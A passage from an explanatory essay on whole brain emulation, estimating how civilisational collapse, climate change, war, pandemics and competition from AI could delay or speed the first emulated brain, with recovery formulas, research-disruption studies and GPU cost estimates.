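Rodriguez sets e at 1 in 870,000, an upper limit that other researchers derived from how long the genus *Homo* has survived natural dangers. With W at 30,000 years, the formula gives 97 percent, the bottom of her range.

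The recovery times depend heavily on the row for institutions, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. A societal collapse in Kemp's sense would destroy much of what must survive for that row to apply. Without that row, the combined effect is only 0.5 to 9, so rebuilding industry could take almost twice as long as creating it did. The odds of eventual recovery depend less on it, since even with the longest resulting wait, about 165,000 years, the formula still gives an 84 percent chance.

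The odds stay high because the calculation treats industry as certain to return if people survive long enough. Baum and colleagues doubt this, which accounts for most of the gap between one half and 97 percent. Industrialisation has arisen independently only once, so there isn't enough evidence to tell which view is right.

Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020. When she published it more than two years later, she warned that parts were probably wrong and said she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely. Her biggest worry was warming severe enough to make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. Baum and colleagues note that greenhouse gases could also postpone the next ice age by 30,000 to 500,000 years, giving survivors more time. They do not reach a conclusion about the net effect.

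The philosopher William MacAskill is also optimistic. *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on a chapter of his book *What We Owe the Future*, concludes that humanity would probably recover from losing 99 percent of its people, though it might take centuries. In a comment on the video, the researcher Haydn Belfield agrees that an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely. But MacAskill (2022) made an exception for a world that had used up all its fossil fuels, citing an essay in which Lewis Dartnell, who advised Rodriguez, found that reindustrialising without them would be difficult.

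Survivors could not simply repeat Britain's path, because people have already burned the coal that was easiest to reach. Mainly for this reason, Baum and colleagues expect successive civilisations to be smaller. Rodriguez replies that enough accessible coal remains. In 2018 a single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's total output in 1850. Survivors could also burn charcoal and use wind and water power. She is probably right about a collapse that happens soon, but her argument weakens with every decade of mining. She also doubts that the resources would last through many collapses. Metal is less of a problem, since cities and landfills hold much of it in refined form.

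### From surplus food to brain maps

Emulation needs a more advanced society than most discussions of recovery cover. Rodriguez draws on Dartnell's book *The Knowledge* to describe the early stages of rebuilding. Survivors would need fertiliser from manure, wood ash and crushed bones, and seed for old crop varieties, since some modern ones yield little without industrial farming. With good tools and crop rotation, one farm worker could feed five other people, who would then be free to do other work.

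Some survivors would make charcoal, melt down scrap metal and fire bricks for kilns. They would need glass, lime for mortar, and acids for fertiliser and batteries. Windmills and water wheels could then drive generators. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, a little over half the energy the average American uses.

Electron microscopes would come later, because they need good vacuum pumps, precise machining and stable high voltages. Historically, the first electron microscope was built in 1931, about fifty years after the first public power stations opened in 1882. Researchers published the worm connectome in 1986, after tracing the neurons largely by hand. A society with 1950s technology could therefore have mapped a worm if someone had paid for years of tracing.

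Emulating larger brains requires modern chips. A 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, so a mouse brain would take some 35,000 of them and a human brain about 43 million, not counting the links between them. Electricity would be a much smaller problem. Schons estimates that a human brain would need 20,000 GPUs, which at roughly 700 watts each would use the output of about 2,500 of those windmills. A small industrial region could build the windmills but not the GPUs, which depend on extremely pure materials, specialised machines and a market large enough to pay for the factories. Computing could therefore easily become the bottleneck in a rebuilt world.

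A collapse could also leave too few people to develop emulation. Fewer than 500 people now work directly on it, or about one in 16 million. If 1 percent of humanity survived, the same share of those 80 million people would be five. The survivors could train more, but every specialist would be one fewer person for farming, medicine or repairs. At a growth rate of 1 percent a year, 80 million people would take about 460 years to become 8 billion. If successive civilisations tend to be smaller, as Baum and colleagues expect, they might regain steam power, electricity and radio but never have enough workers or customers for advanced chips.

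Small populations also lose skills more easily. Rodriguez describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that most learners end up slightly worse than their teachers, but that a large group makes up for this because a few learners surpass their teachers. In a small group, this may not happen often enough. The people of the Torres Islands in the Pacific lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes, even though they lived by the sea and canoes would have been useful to them. Tacit knowledge of how to stain and section a brain would disappear much sooner, because survivors would have no use for it for centuries.

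### What archives and preserved brains would be worth

Digital brain maps would not last through even a fast recovery. Hard drives wear out in about five years, so someone would have to copy the files about twenty times over a century, with working electronics throughout. Paper and microfilm can last for centuries in a dry climate. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

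Librarians have considered making such an archive before. After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, feared that atomic weapons could end much of civilisation, and asked his chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about burying microfilm copies of the printed record around the country. Metcalf's rough plan covered 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. The two men dropped the idea, partly to avoid causing panic and partly because they expected libraries in university towns to survive.

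A fly connectome would fit into such an archive. At 50 connections per page, the male fly's 125 million connections would fill 2.5 million pages, one percent of Metcalf's plan. A human brain has hundreds of trillions of connections and would need at least 20,000 times as many pages as the whole plan.

Even the fly map would be of limited use. It took 44 person-years to make, so a society that had already rebuilt its microscopes and computers could make another with relatively little work. Instructions would probably save more time than the map. A few thousand pages of staining protocols, microscope designs and tracing programs would spare later researchers many failed experiments, even if they had to relearn the manual skills. They would also know that the method works, which nobody knew before 1986.

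Some organisations keep human brains in liquid nitrogen for people who hoped to be revived or emulated later. The nitrogen slowly boils away, so the brains would thaw within months if a collapse stopped staff from topping it up. A brain fixed with chemicals and set in resin would need no cooling and might last far longer, but nobody knows whether a whole human brain would remain readable after centuries.

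Neither kind of preserved brain would bring the first emulation closer, since a society able to scan brains would have plenty of fresh ones. Preservation matters to the person whose brain it is, because if the brain thaws, nobody can ever emulate that person, even if a later civilisation emulates many others.

### The chance of regaining the capability

In the earlier survival formula, r included the decision to build an emulation. Here it is only the chance that people regain the capability to build one. With s for the share of futures that stay undisturbed until the capability arrives, the formula becomes

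s + (1 − s) × r

A hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year leaves an 82 percent chance of remaining undisturbed for 40 years. If r is 80 percent, the total is 82 + 18 × 0.8, or about 96 percent. The table also covers a rate of 1 percent a year, which leaves a 67 percent chance of remaining undisturbed for 40 years and a 37 percent chance for 99 years.

| Chance of recovery, r | 82% undisturbed | 67% undisturbed | 37% undisturbed |
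|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| 20% | 86% | 74% | 50% |
| 50% | 91% | 84% | 69% |
| 80% | 96% | 93% | 87% |
| 97% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

Baum and colleagues' estimate is 50 percent and Rodriguez's is 97 percent. Switching between them changes the total by eight points in the first column and 29 in the last, so the difference matters much more to someone who expects emulation in 2125, as the median neuroscientist does, than to someone who expects it in the 2060s.

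These hazard rates are higher than any of the forecasts above. The tournament's figures allow a more direct estimate of the chance that collapse prevents emulation. The experts' figures give a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2064 and a 3 percent chance of extinction. If people recover from everything short of extinction, the chance that collapse prevents emulation is 3 percent. If half of the catastrophes that people survive end in permanent stagnation, it is 7 percent. The superforecasters' figures give a range of 0.5 to 2.5 percent under the same assumptions. The upper figures are probably too high, because many disasters that killed a tenth of humanity would leave industry intact.

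The experts' estimates also limit r, averaged over all catastrophes, to at most about 70 percent, because they consider extinction 30 percent as likely as catastrophe. The superforecasters' estimates limit it to about 89 percent. Rodriguez's estimate of 97 percent is compatible with both limits because it applies only to collapses that leave survivors.

A recovered civilisation could also collapse again before it finished the work. If every attempt has the same chance s of staying undisturbed and every collapse the same chance r of leading to another attempt, the total falls to

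s / (1 − (1 − s) × r)

With s at 82 percent and r at 80 percent, this makes almost no difference, and the total is still about 96 percent. With s at 37 percent, it lowers the total from 87 to 75 percent. Even 75 percent is too high if each civilisation leaves its successor less coal and fewer rich ores.

All these totals are for being able to build an emulation, but a society might still choose not to build one. If three out of four capable civilisations did, the 96 percent would fall to 72 percent.

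## Climate change, war and other emergencies that redirect effort

A society can keep its universities and chip factories and still stop working on emulation because something more urgent takes the money or the people. COVID-19 drew many scientists away from their usual work in 2020. A major war would draw away many more, and climate change could divert money and people for generations.

### Money

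Whole brain emulation would probably cost too little to compete directly with climate policy for funding. Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* puts worldwide spending on cutting emissions and adapting to warming at $1.9 trillion in 2023 and more than $2 trillion in 2024. A $30 billion human emulation spread over 15 years would cost $2 billion a year, about a thousandth of the 2024 total. Even a project ten times as expensive would cost only about 1 percent of that total, so cancelling it would do little for the climate.

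Climate spending and whole brain emulation would not draw on one budget. About half of climate finance is private, and someone who invests in a solar farm expects a return. They would compete for research grants. A government that wanted better batteries or hardier crops might pay for them by cutting neuroscience, and brain mapping is a small enough field to lose most of its funding without many people noticing.

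A more serious problem is that warming could make everyone poorer. Neal, Newell and Pitman (2025), in *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damages of severe warming*, added the effect of bad weather in other countries to three existing economic models. Under very high emissions, this raised the average projected loss in 2100 from about 11 percent of world output to about 40 percent. Economists disagree widely about such estimates, and emissions may well be lower, but the two figures give a usable range.

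Suppose that the loss builds up at a steady rate d per year, and that research slows in proportion to output. A project that would have taken 38 years, which is the time left until Sandberg's median date of 2064, now takes T years, where

(1 − exp(−dT)) / d = 38

A 40 percent loss by 2100 corresponds to a d of about 0.7 percent, which makes T 44 years and moves the date to 2070. The 11 percent loss would delay it by just over a year. Lost growth on this scale would therefore delay emulation modestly but not prevent it.

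Climate change could do more harm by making other crises more likely than by slowing growth or using up money. As an illustration, if warming doubled the annual risk of a serious disruption from 0.5 to 1 percent, the chance of reaching 2064 without one would fall from 83 to 68 percent.

### Political attention

Politicians also have limited time, and some programmes shrink unless somebody acts to save them. The BRAIN Initiative, for example, has lost its Cures Act supplement, and only Congress can replace the money. If legislators spent the session on a war or a series of floods, they could run out of time to replace it without ever deciding against brain mapping.

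Governments in a crisis also want quick results. In *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, Gross and Sampat (2021) describe speed as a paramount objective of research policy in a crisis and say it may call for different tools than in normal years. A vaccine can help within months, whereas a mouse emulation might take a decade and do nothing to address the emergency.

### Closed laboratories

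In April 2020, a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Myers, Tham and colleagues surveyed 4,535 lead researchers in the United States and Europe for *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists* (2020). Their average working week had shrunk from 61 hours to 54, and their research time had fallen by 24 percent. Fields that rely on laboratory work, such as biochemistry, lost 30 to 40 percent of their research time. Mathematics, computer science and economics lost the least, and the gap between fields was up to fourfold.

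Emulation needs both laboratory work and computer modelling. Modellers can work from home if they have access to a computer, but sectioning a brain requires a laboratory. A similar emergency would therefore delay scanning more than modelling, and scanning already has further to go than computing.

Building closures were only one cause of lost research time. Outside the bench sciences, personal circumstances best explained the changes. Scientists with a child aged five or younger reported a 17 percent larger decline in research time than otherwise similar colleagues. In a field with a few hundred specialists, school closures could delay a project even if its laboratory stayed open. The exact percentages are uncertain because only 1.6 percent of the scientists contacted replied, and those with the most to complain about may have been the most likely to reply.

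Research with patients was especially vulnerable to disruption. *How have COVID‐19 stringency measures changed scholarly activity?* found a significant fall in newly registered clinical trials, and cites an NIH statement that about 80 percent of trials unrelated to COVID-19 had stopped. Recording from inside human brains also requires access to hospitals, because researchers usually do it in patients who need electrodes for epilepsy or another illness. A mouse project would avoid this problem, but researchers would have to check a human emulation against human data.

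### Projects that never started

Scientists' working hours had mostly recovered by January 2021. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, repeated the survey that month, bringing the total to 6,982 responses. They found that scientists were working 2.2 hours a week less than before the pandemic, compared with 7.1 hours less in April 2020.

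About a third of the respondents had worked on COVID-19 during 2020, and their output hardly changed. The rest reported 9 percent fewer publications than in 2019, 15 percent fewer submissions and 36 percent fewer new projects, so the losses were larger at earlier stages of research. These scientists normally started about three projects a year, so each started roughly one fewer.

Riccaboni and Verginer (2022), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*, found a similar shift in published papers. They analyzed 3.6 million life-science papers from 2019 and 2020 and ranked about 28,000 medical subjects by how often they appeared together with COVID-19. Output on related subjects rose 6.5-fold on average, while output on unrelated ones fell by 10 to 12 percent. Journals may have exaggerated the shift by rushing pandemic papers into print. Many papers published in 2020 must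 also have reported work begun earlier, so projects that were not started that year would leave a gap in the literature only some years later.

The fall in new projects is the most worrying result for emulation, because the next large step, from small samples to whole brains, is a new project. In Sandberg's model, delaying that step by three years would delay emulation by three years, even if existing laboratories kept working without interruption. The exception is if computers were the last requirement to be met.

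The surveys cannot establish why scientists started less new work. Laboratory closures were probably not the main reason, since the decline was about the same in nearly all fields. Gao and colleagues suggest that scientists missed out on the meetings where new ideas and partnerships arise. In 9.5 million papers, they found that the share of co-authors who had never published together before fell by about 5 percent in work unrelated to COVID-19 and rose by about 40 percent in work on it. Emulation may depend on such meetings more than most fields do, because it needs chemists, microscopists and programmers who might not otherwise meet.

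### The price of a new subject

Emergencies also draw scientists to new topics through grants. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, the economist Kyle Myers (2019) studied NIH competitions that each set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as children's brain tumours. He measured how closely each scientist's earlier papers matched the topic, then used their decisions about whether to apply to estimate how much money would make changing direction worthwhile. To change their research by 30 percent, a shift he often saw in the data, scientists would have to expect about $4 million, far more than any common NIH grant provides.

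He also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more and moved towards the topic, but both effects faded after four or five years.

These results suggest that brain mapping could keep most of its people through a modest emergency programme, and that many of those who left would gradually return. It would have much less protection against a full mobilisation. If one in ten of the 500 people who work directly on emulation leads a laboratory, offering each of those 50 leaders $4 million would cost $200 million. A government at war could easily afford that, although moving from neurons to crops or missiles is a bigger change than 30 percent and would cost more.

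Urgency can also draw scientists to a new subject without large grants. A third of the scientists surveyed worked on COVID-19 in 2020, and few of them can have received $4 million to do so. Their usual work had become harder, and COVID-19 research offered an obvious purpose and a good chance of publication.

In a later version of the study, *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, perhaps enough to make up for the extra cost. This would benefit the emergency programme but weaken the fields those scientists left. Once they had settled into another subject, a funder would have to pay the switching cost again to bring them back to brain mapping.

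### Power

The model that produced the 2064 date also estimates how much electricity the first emulation would use. If C is the number of operations per second that the brain model requires, and e(t) is the number a computer can perform per joule of energy in year t, then

power = C / e(t)

In most scenarios the result is far above the roughly 20 watts a human brain uses, and in some it exceeds the world's electricity output. Sandberg did not include the cost of this energy, but he thought it might hold back emulation around the middle of the century, especially if computers were the last requirement to be met. If neuroscience came last, computers would have had longer to become efficient, and an emulation might need very little power.

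Sandberg's most extreme results are probably too extreme. His model samples the price of computing and its energy efficiency independently, so a scenario can include computers that are very cheap but very inefficient. He expects the two to improve together in practice.

Estimates based on current hardware are much lower. The 20,000 GPUs in Schons's estimate would draw about 14 megawatts at 700 watts each, not counting cooling. That is about 1/250,000 of the world's average electricity output of 3.5 terawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity would cost about $12 million. Even if an energy crisis multiplied the price by five, the yearly cost would be far less than the tens of billions of dollars needed to build the emulation.

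The two estimates differ so much mainly because nobody knows how detailed an emulation must be. Schons assumes the simplest possible neurons. Sandberg allows for much more detail, and judges emulation unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10³³ instructions per second, roughly what modelling individual proteins would require. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules (the Landauer limit). If each instruction erased a single bit, a perfectly efficient computer at Sandberg's threshold would use 2.9 terawatts, more than four-fifths of the world's electricity. Only computers that avoided erasing information could use less.

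While it lasted, rationing would therefore make a detailed emulation impossible but only slow down a simple one. With a tenth of the power, a team could run the same simple model at roughly a tenth of the speed, ignoring the power that memory and cooling need at any speed. To run it in real time, the team would have to wait for more efficient chips, which would take about eight years if efficiency doubled every two and a half. The shortage would affect modellers still developing an emulation more than users of a finished one, because modellers have to run a model many times to set its parameters.

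Power shortages might disrupt laboratories more than computers. Scanning a human brain in a year would take 16,000 microscopes. If each used two kilowatts, a guess that includes its laser and its share of the air conditioning, together they would need 32 megawatts, more than twice as much as the GPUs. Laboratories also need a steady supply. A computer can save its work and resume after a power cut, but a cut that thaws a freezer of antibodies or stops a machine halfway through a section can destroy material that took months to prepare.

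### What a war can speed up

Emergencies also prompt new research. From 1941 to 1945, the US Committee on Medical Research paid for work on penicillin, malaria, blood substitutes and other military problems. NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025) counts 590 contracts, worth a total of about $400 million in 2024 dollars. That is less than 1 percent of NIH's current annual spending.

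Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, traced the effects through biomedical papers published between 1930 and 1970. They compared subjects that had received at least one contract with those that had not, and separated subjects that were well developed before the war from those that were not. The established subjects grew quickly during the war, then declined to their 1940 level by 1970. The less developed ones kept growing, and through at least 1970 they had 50 to 100 percent more papers a year than before the war. Papers on penicillins, for example, rose from none a year to 450 at the wartime peak and settled at about 150.

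The less developed subjects the committee picked had grown little before 1940, and military needs differed from what civilian funders had supported. This makes it less likely that the committee picked subjects that were about to grow anyway. Gross and Sampat attribute the lasting growth to what the projects left behind, including new research tools, techniques and collaborations. But growth did not always last. Research on antimalarial drugs surged during the war and then declined.

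This can be true even though targeted grants were found to change a scientist's direction for only four or five years, because a subject can keep growing after its first researchers leave if newcomers use the tools those researchers made. The wartime study is less encouraging for subjects without contracts. It shows that funded subjects pulled ahead of the others, but not whether the others were set back, and in most emergencies emulation would be among the others.

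Brain mapping might occasionally benefit when emergencies redirect research. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored the project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, partly in the hope of improving machine learning. Armed forces also have reasons to study head injuries and artificial limbs. Brain mapping is a small and new enough field that it would benefit for decades if one of them decided it needed brain maps.

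More often, emulation would benefit indirectly, from tools developed for other purposes. The table gives rough judgements of which inputs to emulation would gain.

| Input | Who might want it in an emergency | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faster computers | Armed forces, climate modellers, drug designers | Gain |
| Image-analysis software | Armed forces, for satellite and drone pictures | Some gain |
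| Laboratory robots | Health services, for mass testing | Gain |
| Ordinary microscopes and antibodies | Medical laboratories in a pandemic | Gain later, shortages at first |
| Low-carbon electricity | Governments cutting emissions | Gain |
| Recording activity in living brains | Military medicine | Small gain or loss |
| Cutting and staining whole brains | Almost nobody | Loss |
| Inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure | Almost nobody | Loss |

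An emergency would mostly help the inputs to emulation that already have many other customers, such as computing, and would hurt work that only a few laboratories do. This limits how much an emergency could bring emulation forward, because faster progress in computing would not change the date if the neuroscience were still the last part to be finished.

Laboratory robots are the most promising exception, because handling the tissue of a human brain would take an estimated 1.8 to 3 million hours. Robots that halved the work would save 0.9 to 1.5 million hours. But engineers would have to adapt machines built for nasal swabs to handle slabs of brain, and during a pandemic those engineers would probably be busy with testing.

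### Three years or sixty

After a short emergency, most of the people who worked on emulation would still be available. A two-year emergency that reduced new projects by 36 percent, as the pandemic did for scientists who did not work on COVID-19, would delay the field by about nine months if progress is proportional to the number of projects started. The delay would be shorter if scientists later started some of the projects they had put off.

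A long emergency would change who enters the field. Students choose subjects that have jobs and grants, and after twenty years of emergency those might be in flood defence or weapons. If L is the average length of a career and recruitment falls to a share f of its normal level, the share of the workforce that remains after t years is

f + (1 − f) × exp(−t/L)

The table assumes careers of 30 years and a field that would otherwise have stayed the same size.

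| Length of emergency | Recruitment halved | No recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 95% | 90% |
| 30 years | 68% | 37% |
| 60 years | 57% | 14% |

If the field recruited no one for 60 years, only about 70 of the 500 people who now work directly on emulation would remain. Even that figure is too high, because the formula implies implausibly long careers for a few people. Many of the manual skills would have been lost when the others left, and those remaining would have to train a new workforce before a large project could begin.

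Climate change is more likely to last for generations than a war or a pandemic, but it would probably divert a smaller share of scientists at any one time. If it did permanently reduce new projects by 36 percent, the 38 years of work left until 2064 would take 59 years, and emulation would arrive in about 2085. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the extra time would lower the chance of reaching emulation without a serious disruption from 68 to 55 percent.

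## Competition from artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence could do most of the jobs people have in mind for whole brain emulations. That could draw money and people away from emulation permanently, whereas an emergency does so only until it ends. AI could also speed up emulation, because AI software already does much of the work of mapping brains. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that human-level AI would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation without necessarily ruling it out, and that powerful AI could greatly accelerate neuroscience.

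They also thought that emulation research might help AI, for example if someone found an efficient way to simulate the learning rules of the cortex. AI has since advanced quickly with little such help. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, may well arrive before the late 2040s, when Schons expects the first human emulation.

### Which uses would remain

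One early hope was that emulations would do paid work. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises the talks at a meeting near Oxford, where about thirty researchers discussed emulation and AI. Robin Hanson described an economy run by emulations that think much faster than people, most of them copies of the most productive humans. Jacob Cannell, who works in computing, said such an economy would require the total cost of emulation, including scanning brains and running the models, to be no higher than the cost of AGI.

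Cannell's condition applies only to emulations that people build for their labour. He also named a second motive, to continue a particular person's life, and someone who wants to survive will not be satisfied with a cheaper machine that thinks equally well.

As a third motive, the workshop's organisers hoped that emulations would share human values because they were based on human brains, and that developing them faster might make the arrival of AI safer. This would work only if AGI was not too close, a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and that effort created no serious new risks. The three winning project proposals received only $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

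Schons took up the subject for a similar reason, hoping that AI models with human-like thought would be safer. He now says he is less certain because AI has developed so fast, and he puts more weight on medicine and basic science. Rapid progress in AI has therefore weakened the safety argument that brought people into the field.

AI may also compete with emulation in medicine and science. Stanford hopes that its planned "digital twin" of the human brain will guide treatments for individual patients, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026). Individualized treatment is also one of the main promises of emulation. Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). A hospital might not need that understanding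 if the predictions were good enough to choose a drug.

### What an hour of emulation would cost

A memo posted online in 2026 examines whether emulations could compete with AI at cognitive work. Its author disclosed writing it with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and said that the ideas are the author's own, that the main text went through extensive human editing, and that Claude wrote most of the appendices. The memo's running-cost figures depend on those appendices, so the calculation is worth following.

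The memo's cost estimate starts with memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and a model that can learn needs roughly 32 bytes to store the state of each, or about 5 petabytes in total. An H100, the advanced GPU that the memo uses as its unit, holds 80 gigabytes, so a single emulation would need more than 60,000 of them. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces this to about 40,000, and also deleting the weakest synapses reduces it to between 10,000 and 20,000. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 GPUs, which would cost $40,000 an hour at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU per hour.

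These figures all assume that the program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, which saves computation because most neurons fire only a few times a second. If the program instead updated every synapse 10,000 times a second, the emulation would need 400,000 to 1 million GPUs.

Speed is also limited, because the GPUs have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated brain time. By one estimate, an emulation could run at up to about five times the speed of a living brain. An hour of its thinking would then cost between $8,000 and $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times as much as a skilled professional who charges $200 an hour. The same 20,000 GPUs could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If these estimates are right, emulations could not compete with AI at cognitive work, and their value would have to come from tasks that specifically require a human.

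The central estimate is somewhat too low on the memo's own assumptions. The 2 petabytes of memory it allows would fill 25,000 GPUs rather than 20,000, raising the price to $50,000 an hour. The memo also assumes that an emulation would still work after losing many of its weakest synapses, which nobody has tested on a detailed brain model. Keeping those synapses, and storing the numbers involved in learning at full precision, would take 4.5 petabytes, according to an appendix. That would fill about 56,000 GPUs and cost $112,000 an hour.

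Schons also arrived at 20,000 GPUs, but his estimate only weakly supports the memo's. He assumed the simplest possible neurons, whereas the memo starts with more detailed ones and then shrinks the model. Both estimates also draw on the same 2025 survey, which Schons led.

Other assumptions may overstate the cost of emulation. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years, a 40-fold gap closes in about 11 years and a 200-fold gap in about 15. Custom chips could also lower the cost. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a climate-modelling study in which they cut costs 24- to 34-fold. The same saving would reduce $40,000 an hour to about $1,200 to $1,700, or about $240 to $330 per hour of thinking if the emulation ran at five times normal speed. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because GPUs are already fairly specialised and faster processors do not reduce the memory an emulation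 needs.

A developer could also train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. The author thinks this network might reproduce a few seconds of behaviour but doubts that it would capture how a person's beliefs and memories change over months. Even if it did, a network that reproduced only behaviour would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

Emulations might therefore become cheaper than human workers. They seem much less likely to become cheaper than AI, because cheaper chips and better programs would also make AI cheaper. An emulation also has to reproduce the parts of the brain that control breathing and balance, which an AI model built for office work can leave out. The memo's conclusion is sound even if its price is wrong by a factor of ten, provided AGI exists by then.

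### Money, people and memory chips

The same author estimates that spending on emulation itself is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. If the two figures were $30 million and $300 billion, AI would receive 10,000 times as much.

The first figure is a guess, and it depends on what counts as emulation. For example, Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images used to map a fly's entire brain, now has a $19 million project. *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that he wants to make the same kind of microscopy available to biologists with smaller projects, rather than map another enormous connectome. The work could improve tools that emulation needs, but that isn't its purpose. Counting a few such projects would change the total considerably.

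Donors and governments interested in ambitious computing projects may always choose AI over emulation, even though all of emulation's funding would make no difference to an AI company. But AI has also made some companies and people rich enough to pay for emulation easily. One percent of a $200 billion annual AI budget would be $2 billion a year, enough to fund a $30 billion human emulation over 15 years.

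Competition for people is more direct, because AI companies want the programmers who write neuron-tracing software. Losing ten of them would hardly matter to the AI industry but could stop a tracing project. Foresight Institute also lists recruitment among the field's obstacles, partly because universities tend to sideline risky, long-term work. AI tools can replace some of the programmers who leave for AI companies, since writing software is one of AI's strengths. They are much less able to replace people who can stain and section brains, but AI companies have less reason to hire those people.

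Brain emulation also competes with AI for memory chips, which AI data centres have made scarce in 2026. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing speed. Laboratories also need at least a terabyte of working memory to analyse recordings of a million neurons' activity. A table of the correlations between every pair of 100,000 neurons takes 80 gigabytes. The table grows with the square of the number of neurons, so it would take 8 terabytes for a million neurons.

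The memory shortage will probably not delay the first human emulation. Chipmakers have many years to build factories before anyone needs petabytes of memory for a human brain, and Schons estimates that a simple mouse model would fit into 1 or 2 terabytes. In the longer run, AI has probably helped, because spending on AI funds the development of chips that brain modellers can use. They benefit less than AI companies do, because much of an AI chip's power comes from circuits that multiply dense tables of numbers, whereas the connections in a brain are sparse and irregular.

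### How much AI has sped up brain mapping

The best evidence that AI can speed up emulation comes from proofreading. Google's PATHFINDER proposes ways to join the fragments that tracing software leaves, and uses what it learned from thousands of human-checked examples to judge whether the resulting shape looks like a real neuron. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, by Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, reports that the system made about a tenth as many errors on axons from mouse cortex as the best previous method. The paper calculates that people could proofread a mouse brain up to 84 times as fast as earlier estimates had assumed.

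An 84-fold saving would cut the Wellcome Trust's estimate for proofreading a mouse connectome from $7–21 billion to $83–250 million. Schons gives the new rate as about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. If this means an hour of human work, as the size of the saving suggests, a mouse brain would still take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. A human brain would take almost 9 million person-years. Proofreading would have to speed up by another factor of 900 to bring that down to 10,000.

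Many experts expect proofreading to become almost fully automatic within a few years, according to Schons, but recent projects have not reached that point. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that 29 experts spent 44 person-years over three years proofreading the male fly connectome, which was published in September 2026. They were correcting the output of modern tracing software. Much of their work predates the newest AI, so the next fly would probably need less proofreading. But *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) still describes proofreading as the largest cost in making a connectome.

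Teams can save labour by stopping before the map is perfect. *Autoproof* (2025) explains that checking every part of a large map is already impractical, so proofreaders aim to assign a certain share of the connections to known neurons. Martinez and her co-authors found that some overall properties of the network stabilise as proofreading continues, which lets a team estimate when further corrections will add little. Such a map may still not be good enough for an emulation, because a few wrong connections that don't affect a study of how a circuit is organised could change how a model of it behaves.

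AI may prove less useful for working out how neurons behave. By late 2026 AI systems could do original mathematics and carry out long programming projects with little help, and in both cases a computer can check much of the result. But checking a model of a brain requires recordings from a living one, and these are scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that even for the worm *C. elegans*, a highly predictive model trained on data alone would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist. AI can choose which experiments to do next, but people or machines still have to carry them out.

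### From AGI to emulation

A simple formula shows how far the slow laboratory work that Schons worries about would limit the gains from AI. If AI can make a share p of the work k times as fast, the time needed falls to

(1 − p) + p / k

of what it was. Suppose that 22 years of work remain and that AI makes half of it 80 times as fast. The work would still take 11 years, and even an infinitely fast AI could not reduce it below that. If AI could speed up 90 percent of the work by the same factor, it would take about two and a half years.

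The memo accepts that laboratory work limits how fast the project could go, but argues that an AGI could finish this work much sooner by running many experiments at once. Preparing the tissue would take at least several weeks. Neurons grown in dishes to study how they learn need one to three months to mature. The project would then have to scan and emulate at least one mouse before risking a human brain, since scanning destroys the brain and a missing measurement could make the scan useless. The memo estimates that these steps would take about six months if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, but considers more than a year more realistic.

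A year is probably close to the minimum. According to one of the memo's appendices, the world produces a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds a year. At 400 a year, making the 16,000 needed to scan a human brain within a year would take 40 years. Production could expand, but that would require building more factory capacity, and finishing the scan in three months would take four times as many microscopes. It is also unclear how many experiments on neurons the project would need. A million would cost about $100 million, while 100 million would cost $5–10 billion.

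Some tests also cannot be sped up, however clever the experimenter is. To find out whether an emulated mouse forgets at the same rate as a living one over six months, researchers have to watch the living mouse for six months.

Earlier predictions are a reason for caution. According to Foresight Institute, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome suggested at the 2023 workshop that uploading a human brain might be possible within five years, and that scanning one could take a year and cost less than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has a complete map of a mouse brain.

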